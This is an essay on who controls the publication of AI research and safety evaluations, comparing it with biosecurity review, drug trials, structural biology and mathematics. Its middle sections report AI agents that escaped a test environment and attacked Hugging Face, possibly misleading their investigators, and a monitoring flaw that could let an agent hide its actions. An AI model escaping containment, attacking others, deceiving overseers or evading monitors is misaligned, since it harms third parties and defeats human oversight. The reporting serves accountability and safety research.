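OpenAI's caution also made its claims harder to check, because until November outsiders could test them only on smaller versions of the model. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, Shevlane explains why people resisted this kind of caution. AI researchers share a model so that others can verify that it performs as described, so they see it first as a scientific object and only then as a potentially hazardous machine. Shevlane says this gives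 models a kind of "diplomatic immunity". The thesis, which also covers the GPT-3 service and the ethics rules of AI conferences, concludes that attempts to change how researchers share their work had achieved only minor successes.

### Two influenza papers

Biologists had faced a similar dispute in 2011, but theirs involved an outside body. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual substitute for people in influenza research. H5N1 rarely infects people, but more than half of those known to have caught it had died. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US government, which had funded both studies, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers.

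In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments, and it explained its reasons publicly the following month. The plan depended on the government giving the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them, but nobody found a practical way to do that. In February 2012 participants at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that the papers should be published in full after a delay. People who monitor bird flu wanted to know which mutations to look for.

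The board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts, and voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. It said the revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable misuse, and that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance. Fouchier had also made it clearer that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. Meanwhile, the government had introduced a new policy for overseeing such research.

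The board could only advise, and the government accepted its advice. The authors and journals decided whether to publish, although the Dutch authorities made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his manuscript abroad. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The board's review was not fully independent, since the government that convened it had paid for the research. Michael Osterholm, one of the six members outvoted on Fouchier's paper, complained that the organisers had tilted the March meeting towards publication. But his complaint, the votes and the reasons on each side are public. Virologists who thought the first recommendation was wrong could answer it point by point, and within four months the board had changed its mind. A DeepMind scientist whose paper fails internal review may get an explanation, but the public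 does not, so nobody outside the company can argue that the reviewers made a mistake.

A company could object that it owes the public less because taxpayers funded the influenza studies but not Gemini. Reviewing hundreds of papers a year would also be slow, since the board spent months on two. These are good reasons not to copy the arrangement for ordinary commercial secrets, but they are weaker when a company says it is withholding something to protect the public.

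### Telling a commercial motive from a safety motive

Companies often cite both competition and safety when they withhold information about their models. OpenAI left GPT-4's size, architecture and training method out of its March 2023 technical report, citing the competitive landscape and safety. Anthropic gave much the same reasons a year later for keeping Claude 3 Sonnet proprietary. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition for withholding GPT-4's details, though he expected that to change. In another part of the interview, quoted by Fox Business, he said that for a sufficiently powerful AI "it just does not make sense to open-source".

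Without that interview, readers could not have known which reason mattered more, because secrecy protects a company's lead whatever the motive. DeepMind's reported decision to block the paper on OpenAI's weaknesses is even harder to interpret. It might have protected ChatGPT's users while OpenAI fixed the problem, or kept OpenAI from responding with an unflattering study of DeepMind. The scientists' account supports the second explanation, but an outsider who knew only that the paper had been withheld could not tell which was right.

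People who know why a paper was held back may not be free to say. In October 2026 Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who had just left DeepMind, posted a clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024 and said it barred him from ever criticizing the company. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that dozens of staff in Britain joined an internal discussion about the clause. Google then told staff it would not enforce the clause against people who leave. It dropped the lifetime restriction for new employees but did not change existing contracts.

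The clause covers speech and is separate from the rules on papers, but it makes those rules harder to examine. A scientist who believed that managers had blocked a paper to protect Gemini might break the agreement by saying so. British law overrides such clauses for certain disclosures in the public interest, such as those about crimes or dangers to health, but a complaint about an unpublished benchmark result probably would not qualify. Google may never have sued anyone under it, but *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes an employee who thought the clause's purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

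Outsiders can sometimes infer why a company withheld a result from what it does with that result. Google's 2023 rule allowed publication once the company had had a chance to use a finding in a product. That makes sense only as a commercial rule, since using a dangerous technique in a product first doesn't make it safer. A company worried about a technique would be slow to use it as well as to publish it, and would probably warn the government and even its competitors in confidence. A six-month delay alone does not show the motive. DeepMind imposed one to protect its lead, and OpenAI took longer with GPT-2, citing safety.

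Companies could make this much easier to judge without revealing any research. They could publish their review policy, including what counts as "strategic" and who decides. Once a year, they could report how many papers they approved, delayed and refused, the reason for each decision, and how many of the refused papers contained results unfavourable to their own models. If a company refused 5% of the favourable papers and 60% of the unfavourable ones, readers would know to be sceptical when it next published a comparison that favoured its own models. When a company released a paper it had held back, it could state at the top how long the delay was and why.

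Readers would have to trust those figures, but the company could easily make cheating harder by publishing each paper's hash when the paper enters review. A hash is a short string calculated from the file. Nobody can recover the paper from it, but anyone who later obtains the paper can recalculate the hash and confirm that the document is the same. A public list of dated hashes would show how many papers went into review and how long each had waited. It would not show why some papers never appeared, and it would miss any study that a researcher never wrote up because a refusal seemed certain.

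Someone outside the company would have to read the papers to check its reasons for holding them back. A company could keep its commercial secrets as long as it labelled them as commercial. If it claimed that a paper was too dangerous to publish, it would have to show the paper to a small independent panel, which would publish its vote and as much of its reasoning as it safely could. The panel would see few papers, since making the claim would now require outside review. The influenza board did roughly this with two papers that described how to make a deadly virus more contagious, so such a panel should be able to review an interpretability paper.

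## Who decides what outside evaluators may publish

External evaluators read AI companies' confidential material and publish reports about it, usually under an agreement that gives the company some say over what they publish. In the autumn of 2026, evaluators and companies argued over how much say the companies should have. An investigation published in August 2026 is a useful example because its three authors explained how they had negotiated and edited it.

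### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and one from Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits. Their findings came out on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

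The two sides agreed at the outset on seven questions, including one added at OpenAI's request, and OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover. Those dates excluded related misbehaviour that had begun in May and an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. The researchers also agreed not to examine whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how such behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. Agreeing not to examine a question keeps its answer out of the report, just as a redaction would, though this report does list the excluded questions. OpenAI published its own 37-page account the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had not seen it beforehand and did not vouch for it.

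The evaluators had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises at the end of July. In their first draft, they raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, and the company invited them back for two days in early August. In their second draft, they pointed out that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again in mid-August.

On the first two visits, the researchers worked from about 285 records of individual agents' actions. OpenAI had picked these records by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third visit, they received 1,196 records, chosen by a simpler search for every agent that had used the agents' main communication channel. To test the larger set, the researchers took 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its sender. They concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. If they had published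 after two days, as planned, their report would have relied on the much smaller sample that OpenAI had picked.

The researchers were always free to describe the scope and general terms of their work. OpenAI could remove anything else that was not already public. The two sides tried to agree on wording to mark each cut. The report opens with a statement that, apart from what the text notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The marked cuts include some figures and background on how the company trained and used the main model behind the attack. OpenAI also allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the models' written reasoning. The private version had more than a hundred, so the researchers paraphrased some of the rest.

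OpenAI's comments led to corrections and to changes in the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. These edits are harder for readers to judge than the redactions, because the redactions are marked and the edits are not. Any fair investigator lets the subject correct errors. But moving a finding from the opening to the middle of a 91-page report means most readers will miss it, even though no fact has changed. Nobody has shown that this happened here. The researchers could remove the doubt by publishing a list of the non-confidential changes OpenAI requested.

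METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and the researchers knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. In a footnote, they write that these concerns affected their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the report, but that they stand by their conclusions. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis. One of those models had taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

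The finished report was still embarrassing for OpenAI, but nobody could have kept the attack quiet because Hugging Face had already made it public. Findings that outsiders did not know about would be a harder test of the company's restraint, and the two nonprofits produced some that same summer. From 21 July to 11 August, a researcher from each examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions. OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and this time the evaluators were not free to disclose the redactions.

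OpenAI had a good reason to keep the details private, since a published list of vulnerabilities in a security system helps attackers. But that reason doesn't justify concealing that something was left out. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected the safeguards in use, though the evaluators had not checked this. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

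### What the companies promised in September and sought in October

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which is known as embedded evaluation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that these evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence".

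In October Reuters reported that private talks had gone differently. Two people familiar with the discussions said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might carry one laboratory's secrets to another. They were discussing whether to have employees watch the evaluators at work and bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

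Reuters also saw an example of a contract that AI companies already use with some evaluators, which can bar them from including confidential information in their reports without the company's consent. Technology companies put such clauses in many contracts, and they are usually harmless, since a firm that repairs the air conditioning, for example, has no need to publish what it saw. But an embedded evaluator's findings consist largely of information the company has not made public, so the same clause can in effect let the company veto their publication.

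The talks between Anthropic and some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October, according to one person, though Reuters does not report exactly how. Anthropic said that the account did not fairly describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models work and the two sides got to know each other.

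Anthropic's reply confirms part of the story it was disputing. Amodei had said evaluators should be free of editorial control, but a right to approve reports is editorial control, even if it applies only to newcomers and only temporarily. It also gives a new firm a reason to be lenient in its first report on Anthropic, since that is how it would earn better terms. In September, Anthropic had named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and said they were still working out how Faculty would report its findings. Reuters does not say whether Faculty counts as new.

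OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted only confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. In September, the company had promised to let assessors control their findings while allowing laboratories to protect sensitive information. Its stated practice is closer to that promise than approval rights would be, but it is a problem that OpenAI decides what is sensitive.

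### The evaluators' letter and the White House accord

The evaluators had published their own minimum conditions in a letter in September. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to Reuters, the signatories demand independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. The letter does not bind any company, but a common position is useful to evaluators. A company can replace one small nonprofit that refuses its terms, but would find it awkward if all the evaluators refused.

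Retaliation is a concern for employees as well. That autumn OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. But the Hugging Face investigators learned much from talking with nine OpenAI researchers, and future investigators will learn less if staff think talking to them is dangerous.

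On 29 September President Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Reuters notes that the accord does not specify how to conduct these reviews. CNBC lists funding, level of access and reporting structure among the open questions.

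A company could therefore keep its commitment by hiring an evaluator of its choice, on its own terms, and publishing very little. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since cited the accord in support of its evaluation programme. The accord sets no standard for publication, so readers cannot use it to judge whether the programme is good enough.

### OpenAI's terms in November

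On 16 November OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. It described the arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and two of the assessors published the conditions they had accepted.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks examining the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the laboratory has editorial control, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report in advance and may request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive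 the complete findings.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's account of the arrangement, calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes more of Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

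| Assessment of OpenAI | What the public gets | What OpenAI can keep out | Can the evaluators say that something is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | A 91-page report | Any non-public information beyond the scope and terms | Yes |
| METR and Redwood on monitoring | A summary of a 61-page report | Sensitive information | Not independently |
| Transluce | A report, still to come | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Yes, if it affects the conclusions |
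| Apollo Research | Two reports, still to come | Confidential information, and employees' statements that it does not confirm | Yes, with an explanation of how it affects the conclusions |

The last column shows a clear improvement since the summer's monitoring review. Transluce will also report which access requests OpenAI granted and which it declined. But the ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The August investigators could have published findings about only the remaining 5% if they had worked under Transluce's terms.

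Goodfire, an interpretability research company, will analyse OpenAI's models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. It may well find the most interesting things about the models' internals, but it has not made a comparable promise to publish a full report.

Critics compared these arrangements with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and only two seemed able to speak to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors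 investigate. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. This is a fair defence of a pilot, but a weaker explanation of why each assessor should have different rights over its own report.

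### Secrets, deterrence and dependence

The companies' fear for their trade secrets is reasonable, but it is hard to accommodate when the same information is evidence of danger. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the two can overlap, and that this leads to arguments and redactions. One example is the redaction of information about the main model's training in the Hugging Face report. A rival could use that information, but so could anyone trying to judge whether OpenAI's next model will behave the same way.

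Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Transluce's arrangement follows the first half of this advice. A committee that can overrule OpenAI's managers will see everything, but it is part of OpenAI, and the public must trust it to act. Cooling-off periods between jobs, which appear in OpenAI's protocols, are a simpler way to address the fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals, because they limit where evaluators may work without restricting what they publish.

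METR's worry about deterrence is also reasonable. As long as companies invite evaluators voluntarily, a company that dislikes the terms can invite nobody, and a redacted account of the Hugging Face attack was much better than none. But this argument could be used to justify any concession, so evaluators need minimum terms without which they will refuse to take part. A sensible minimum would be the right to publish what they asked for, what they received and whether the cuts affect their conclusions. The August report and the published November terms roughly meet this minimum, but the monitoring review did not.

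Evaluators also had unusual bargaining power that autumn. OpenAI was under pressure over its agents' behaviour, and California had just sued it, so it needed the credibility that METR or Apollo could provide. A company under less pressure could more easily do without them.

The effect of evaluators' dependence on future access is harder to assess. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, partly to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Apart from METR's footnote, there is little direct evidence that this dependence has changed any report on AI, and outsiders cannot compare the drafts with the published versions. Researchers in medicine have been able to make a similar comparison.

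### Drug trials and their sponsors

Drug companies pay for trials of their own products, and for a long time their contracts let them control what the doctors running the trials could publish. In *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (2006), Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues examined the protocols of 44 trials that a Danish ethics committee had approved in the mid-1990s. Forty of the protocols restricted publication, and in 22 the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the published articles mentioned these constraints, so AI evaluators who publish their terms are more open than these trials were.

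In 2001 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members edit leading medical journals, announced that they would not publish studies in which the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. The editors could ask an author to sign a statement accepting responsibility for the work and confirming full access to the data. They accepted that a sponsor might need to read a manuscript first, for perhaps 30 to 60 days, so that it could apply for patents. After that the sponsor could not obstruct publication, even if the results harmed its product.

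These rules covered only the papers that reached a journal, so in 2004 the same editors announced that they would soon require researchers to register their trials. Before enrolling the first patient, researchers had to post a public entry stating what they would test and which outcomes they would measure. Anyone could then notice if no paper followed or if a paper reported different outcomes.

Turner, Matthews and colleagues showed how much evidence could go missing without such a register in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds the results of the trials that companies submit when they seek approval for a drug, whether or not a journal publishes them. The researchers compared the agency's verdicts on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the published literature. Most of the trials predated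 the registration rule.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in agreement with the verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive, but the FDA counted only 38 of 74 trials (51%) as positive. The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data. These figures don't show who was responsible, since authors may not have submitted some papers and journals may have rejected others. But 11 of the published trials had negative or questionable results and were presented as successes, which shows that edits to emphasis can mislead readers even when the results are public.

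A law alone does not ensure that results are published. Since 2007 the United States has required many clinical trials to post their results on a public register, normally within a year. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that 41% of 4,209 trials had met the deadline and 64% had reported at all. Drug companies did better than universities, so commercial motives do not explain every missing result.

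AI evaluators could adopt some of these rules without waiting for a law. The Hugging Face report could not have included the journals' statement about full access after the first two visits, and saying so would have warned readers. Redactions could lapse after a year or two, because details of an old model lose much of their commercial value. A sponsor's right to delay a manuscript similarly lapses after 60 days. Evaluators could also register each assessment before it begins. Transluce and Apollo have done something similar by announcing what they will examine and promising reports. If those reports never appear, people will ask why, whereas they would not know to ask about an evaluation that a company arranged quietly.

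Enforcement would be harder with AI companies. Drug companies want their trials in respected journals because doctors read them, which gave the editors power over the contracts. AI companies publish on their own websites and can sell a model without any journal's approval. The evaluators who signed the September letter could come closest to the editors' refusal by turning down any company that insists on approving their reports. Even then, unpublished reports could still be hard to detect. Turner and colleagues could find the missing antidepressant trials only because a public agency already held the results, and no agency is known to hold a complete set of unredacted reports on AI companies.

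## AI results in medicine, structural biology and mathematics

AI companies can publish findings about their own models wherever they like, but they have also published results in other sciences, which have older rules about what researchers must share. *Nature*, which has a policy on sharing code, published papers on a breast-cancer detector and a program that predicts the shapes of molecules. In 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers on its own terms, and mathematicians could check many of the theorems without access to the model that proved them.

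### A breast-cancer detector without its code

On 1 January 2020 *Nature* published *International Evaluation of an AI System for Breast Cancer Screening* by McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, most of them at Google. They trained a system to find cancer in mammograms and tested it on scans from about 25,900 women in Britain and 3,100 in the United States whose later diagnoses they knew. The system's false-positive rate was lower than that of the radiologists who had first read the scans, by 1.2 percentage points in Britain and 5.7 in the United States. Its false-negative rate was also lower, by 2.7 points in Britain and 9.4 in the United States.

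Google did not release the code or the trained model. The researchers wrote that the code depended too heavily on the company's internal tools and hardware. Other scientists could apply for the British scans through an existing research database, but the American scans came from a hospital and were not public.

*Nature* makes publication conditional on authors sharing their data and code promptly and "without undue qualifications". If new code is central to a paper's main claims, editors and referees can ask to see it, and the authors must tell readers how to get it and what restrictions apply. The editors may reject a paper if important code is unavailable, but they may also accept a reason for withholding it. Machine learning conferences similarly let reviewers judge an author's reason.

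That October the journal published an objection, *Transparency and Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence*, by Benjamin Haibe-Kains of the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto and colleagues. They argued that the original paper had little value to other scientists without the code and the model. They listed settings it had left out, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. Two teams that chose different values for these settings could build different detectors, and neither would know whether it had reproduced Google's. Haibe-Kains and colleagues also pointed out that free tools already existed for packaging code to run on other people's machines.

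McKinney and colleagues published many of the missing settings in an addendum and defended the rest of their decision in a reply. They said that the main software components were already public and that competent researchers could learn from the description. Privacy limited what they could do with the scans. They argued that regulators treat such software as a medical device, so releasing it without oversight could lead to misuse and harm patients. They also mentioned legal liability and the need for companies to earn money from medical technology.

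Privacy justifies withholding the scans but not the code. Even if the code runs only on Google's computers, critics could read it and might find a mistake in how it selected patients or set the threshold for an alarm. The safety argument has some force against letting any clinic download the detector, but much less against sharing it with researchers who agree not to use it on patients. A group at New York University had already published the weights of its own mammography system, which was trained on about a million images.

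Medical researchers can also test such products without access to the weights. In 2020 Salim and colleagues in Stockholm ran three commercial mammography systems on scans from 8,805 women. When each system was set to raise as many false alarms as the first radiologist, the best system found 82% of the cancers and the other two 67%, compared with 77% for the radiologists. The study showed outsiders how much the systems differed, even though the companies stayed anonymous and their models stayed closed. In Sweden's MASAI trial, Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 80,000 women to ordinary screening or to screening with a closed commercial system. Radiologists using the system found 6.1 cancers per thousand women, against 5.1 without it, and had 44% fewer scans to read.

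Doctors mainly need to know whether a detector helps patients, and black-box access is enough to find out. Regulators can keep the product out of hospitals until its maker has shown it is safe and effective. Publishing rules are weaker. In September 2020, a month before the exchange in *Nature*, an international group issued CONSORT-AI, a checklist for trials of AI systems. Authors who follow it must state whether and how others can get the system or its code, but a company can comply by stating that nobody can. The dispute in *Nature* led to an addendum, but Google did not release the model.

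### Deposited structures and AlphaFold 3

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other molecules. In the traditional method, they grow a crystal of the protein, send X-rays through it and record the resulting pattern of spots. They then build a model of where the atoms are and check that it would produce that pattern. Since 1971 they have deposited the results in the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive that started with seven structures.

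Scientists did not always deposit coordinates promptly, because anyone who had them could start designing drugs or planning the next experiment. After a long campaign within the field, *Nature*, *Science* and other leading journals agreed in 1998 to require authors to release coordinates on publication. Since 2008 the archive has also required the X-ray measurements, so a critic can recalculate how well the atomic model fits the data without growing another crystal.

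The rule has exposed at least one apparent fraud. In 2006 *Nature* published a structure of the immune protein C3b. Researchers who knew the protein well examined the deposited measurements and found no trace of the liquid that fills the gaps in every real protein crystal. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where the structure came from, concluded in 2009 that it was probably fabricated. The referees had missed the problem, and a reader with only the paper would have been unlikely to find it.

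The archive also supplied the training data for AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting structures. When the company published AlphaFold 2 in *Nature* in 2021, it released the code and the weights. It handled the release of AlphaFold 3 differently. *Nature* published *Accurate Structure Prediction of Biomolecular Interactions with AlphaFold 3* on 8 May 2024, by Abramson, Adler and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that develops drugs. AlphaFold 3 could predict how proteins fit together with DNA and small molecules such as drugs. In a test on 428 structures, it placed the small molecule within two ångströms (about the width of an atom) of its true position in roughly three quarters of cases, more often than older methods did.

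The paper included pseudocode, an outline of the program in ordinary language and mathematics, but not the code or weights. Outsiders could use a free web server for non-commercial work. At first it allowed ten predictions a day, and users had to pick small molecules from a list of about twenty common ones, so they could not try the program on their own drug candidates. Most of the molecules in the 428 structures were not on the list either, so outsiders could not repeat the test that mattered most to drug designers.

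More than a thousand scientists signed an open letter of protest. Stephanie Wankowicz, James Fraser and the other organisers wrote that a paper nobody could test or use at scale belonged on a company website. One of them, Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, had refereed the paper and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The organisers also objected on grounds of fairness, since AlphaFold 3 existed only because thousands of biologists had obeyed a rule about sharing.

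*Nature* defended its decision in an editorial, *AlphaFold3 — why did Nature publish it without its code?* The editors noted that private companies pay for most of the world's research and do not submit much of it to journals. They thought it better to have such work peer reviewed than to lose it. They also said they make exceptions to the code policy, for instance when releasing code might help someone make a biological weapon.

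The first argument is reasonable, because competitors and critics learn more from even an incomplete paper than from a press release. But peer review is worth less when referees cannot test the program. Biosecurity was a weaker excuse. In mid-May, as the letter was circulating, DeepMind promised to release the program to academics within six months, which suggests that its managers did not think the program especially dangerous. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's scientific work, had acknowledged that the company was also balancing access against Isomorphic's business.

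DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 3 on 11 November 2024, as it had promised. Anyone can download it for non-commercial use. Academics can apply for the weights, but Google decides who gets them, and recipients may not share them or use the predictions to train a competing program. University laboratories with access to the weights can reproduce the published results, but scientists at drug companies cannot use the code or weights for work.

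Other groups had already released their own versions, Baidu in August and the start-up Chai Discovery in September. A few days after DeepMind's release, Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues at MIT published Boltz-1, which they described as comparable in accuracy to AlphaFold 3. They released the weights, training code and data under a licence that also allows commercial use. They could build the model because AlphaFold 3's pseudocode was detailed and the training structures were public. Outsiders who rebuilt the emotion vectors also worked from a detailed description, but there is no public archive of data they could use to train another Claude.

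Researchers can test the method by rebuilding the program, but they need DeepMind's own weights to confirm the results DeepMind reported. Some faults appear in all the versions. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill at the University of Basel took a protein that binds the fuel molecule ATP and, on a computer, removed the parts that hold ATP in place. AlphaFold 3 and several similar programs still put ATP in the same spot. The programs may have memorised where ATP usually binds without learning much about why it binds there. This kind of experiment needs only inputs and outputs, and ATP was one of the few molecules the server allowed.

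The two companies have gone different ways since, as the table shows.

| System | What outsiders received at first | What they received later |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind, July 2021) | Code and weights | Permission to use the weights commercially, from January 2022 |
| AlphaFold 3 (DeepMind and Isomorphic, May 2024) | Paper, pseudocode and a limited server | Code, and weights for approved academics, in November 2024 |
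| AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA (DeepMind, June 2025) | Preprint and an online service for non-commercial use | Code and weights for non-commercial use, with the *Nature* paper of January 2026 |
| IsoDDE, a drug-design system (Isomorphic, February 2026) | A technical report with results but few details of the method | Nothing that would let outsiders rebuild it, as far as is known |

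DeepMind released AlphaGenome's weights together with the journal paper, an improvement on how it released AlphaFold 3. Isomorphic reported that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test, but it published the report itself rather than in a journal, so no editor could ask it to disclose more.

Structural biology's strict sharing rule covers measured structures, and nobody had extended it to programs that predict structures. *Nature* had a code policy that could have filled the gap, but its editors waived it for AlphaFold 3. A letter with a thousand signatures and competition from several rivals probably did more to open the program than the journal did.

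### Checking a proof without the model

A mathematical paper is supposed to contain all its own evidence, so a reader can confirm a theorem by following every step of the proof, without access to a crystal, patient or program. Mathematicians also expect authors to understand the argument, to have verified it themselves and to take full responsibility for it, according to AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). After a big result, authors travel to other universities to explain it and answer questions.

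AI companies began to test these customs in earnest in 2026. In June a group of mathematicians issued the Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. They complained that companies were announcing results in press releases and blog posts, often without a paper (The Indian Express, *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*). OpenAI did publish papers when it presented ten results that summer. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, it took responsibility for their correctness and credited the arguments to its model. Willison (2026) noticed that it did not mention how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve.

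On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries one of seven million-dollar Millennium Prizes. The problem is whether the equations that describe flowing liquids can break down, with the speed becoming infinite in a finite time, and OpenAI said they can. Two weeks later the company said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the same model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems, but it did not yet say how.

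On 6 October, OpenAI put 722 manuscripts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that a family may include several consequences of one result, or alternative proofs. About 300 of the results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*.

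In a Lean proof, every step must follow by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or earlier steps. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails. The check is the same whether a person or an unreleased model wrote the proof. Anyone can download the file and run the check without OpenAI's help, whereas only people at Anthropic can check a claim about Claude's activations.

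People still have to check that the proof adds no axioms of its own and does not use "sorry", the Lean keyword for accepting a step without proof. They also have to read the statement being proved and decide whether it expresses the problem they care about, because the kernel would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. The statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so the method still saves a lot of work.

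Results without a Lean proof need a human referee, and OpenAI acknowledged that some of them might contain errors. Within days the company withdrew three manuscripts, all without Lean proofs, leaving 719, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that researchers found that some of the papers contained nonsensical explanations or repeated earlier work. OpenAI keeps the old versions public and records the corrections.

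### A correct theorem with a different proof

A Lean check also says less about the written paper than one might expect. In Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, three mathematicians show what can happen when an AI system translates a written proof into Lean. Their simplest example is the claim that

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1

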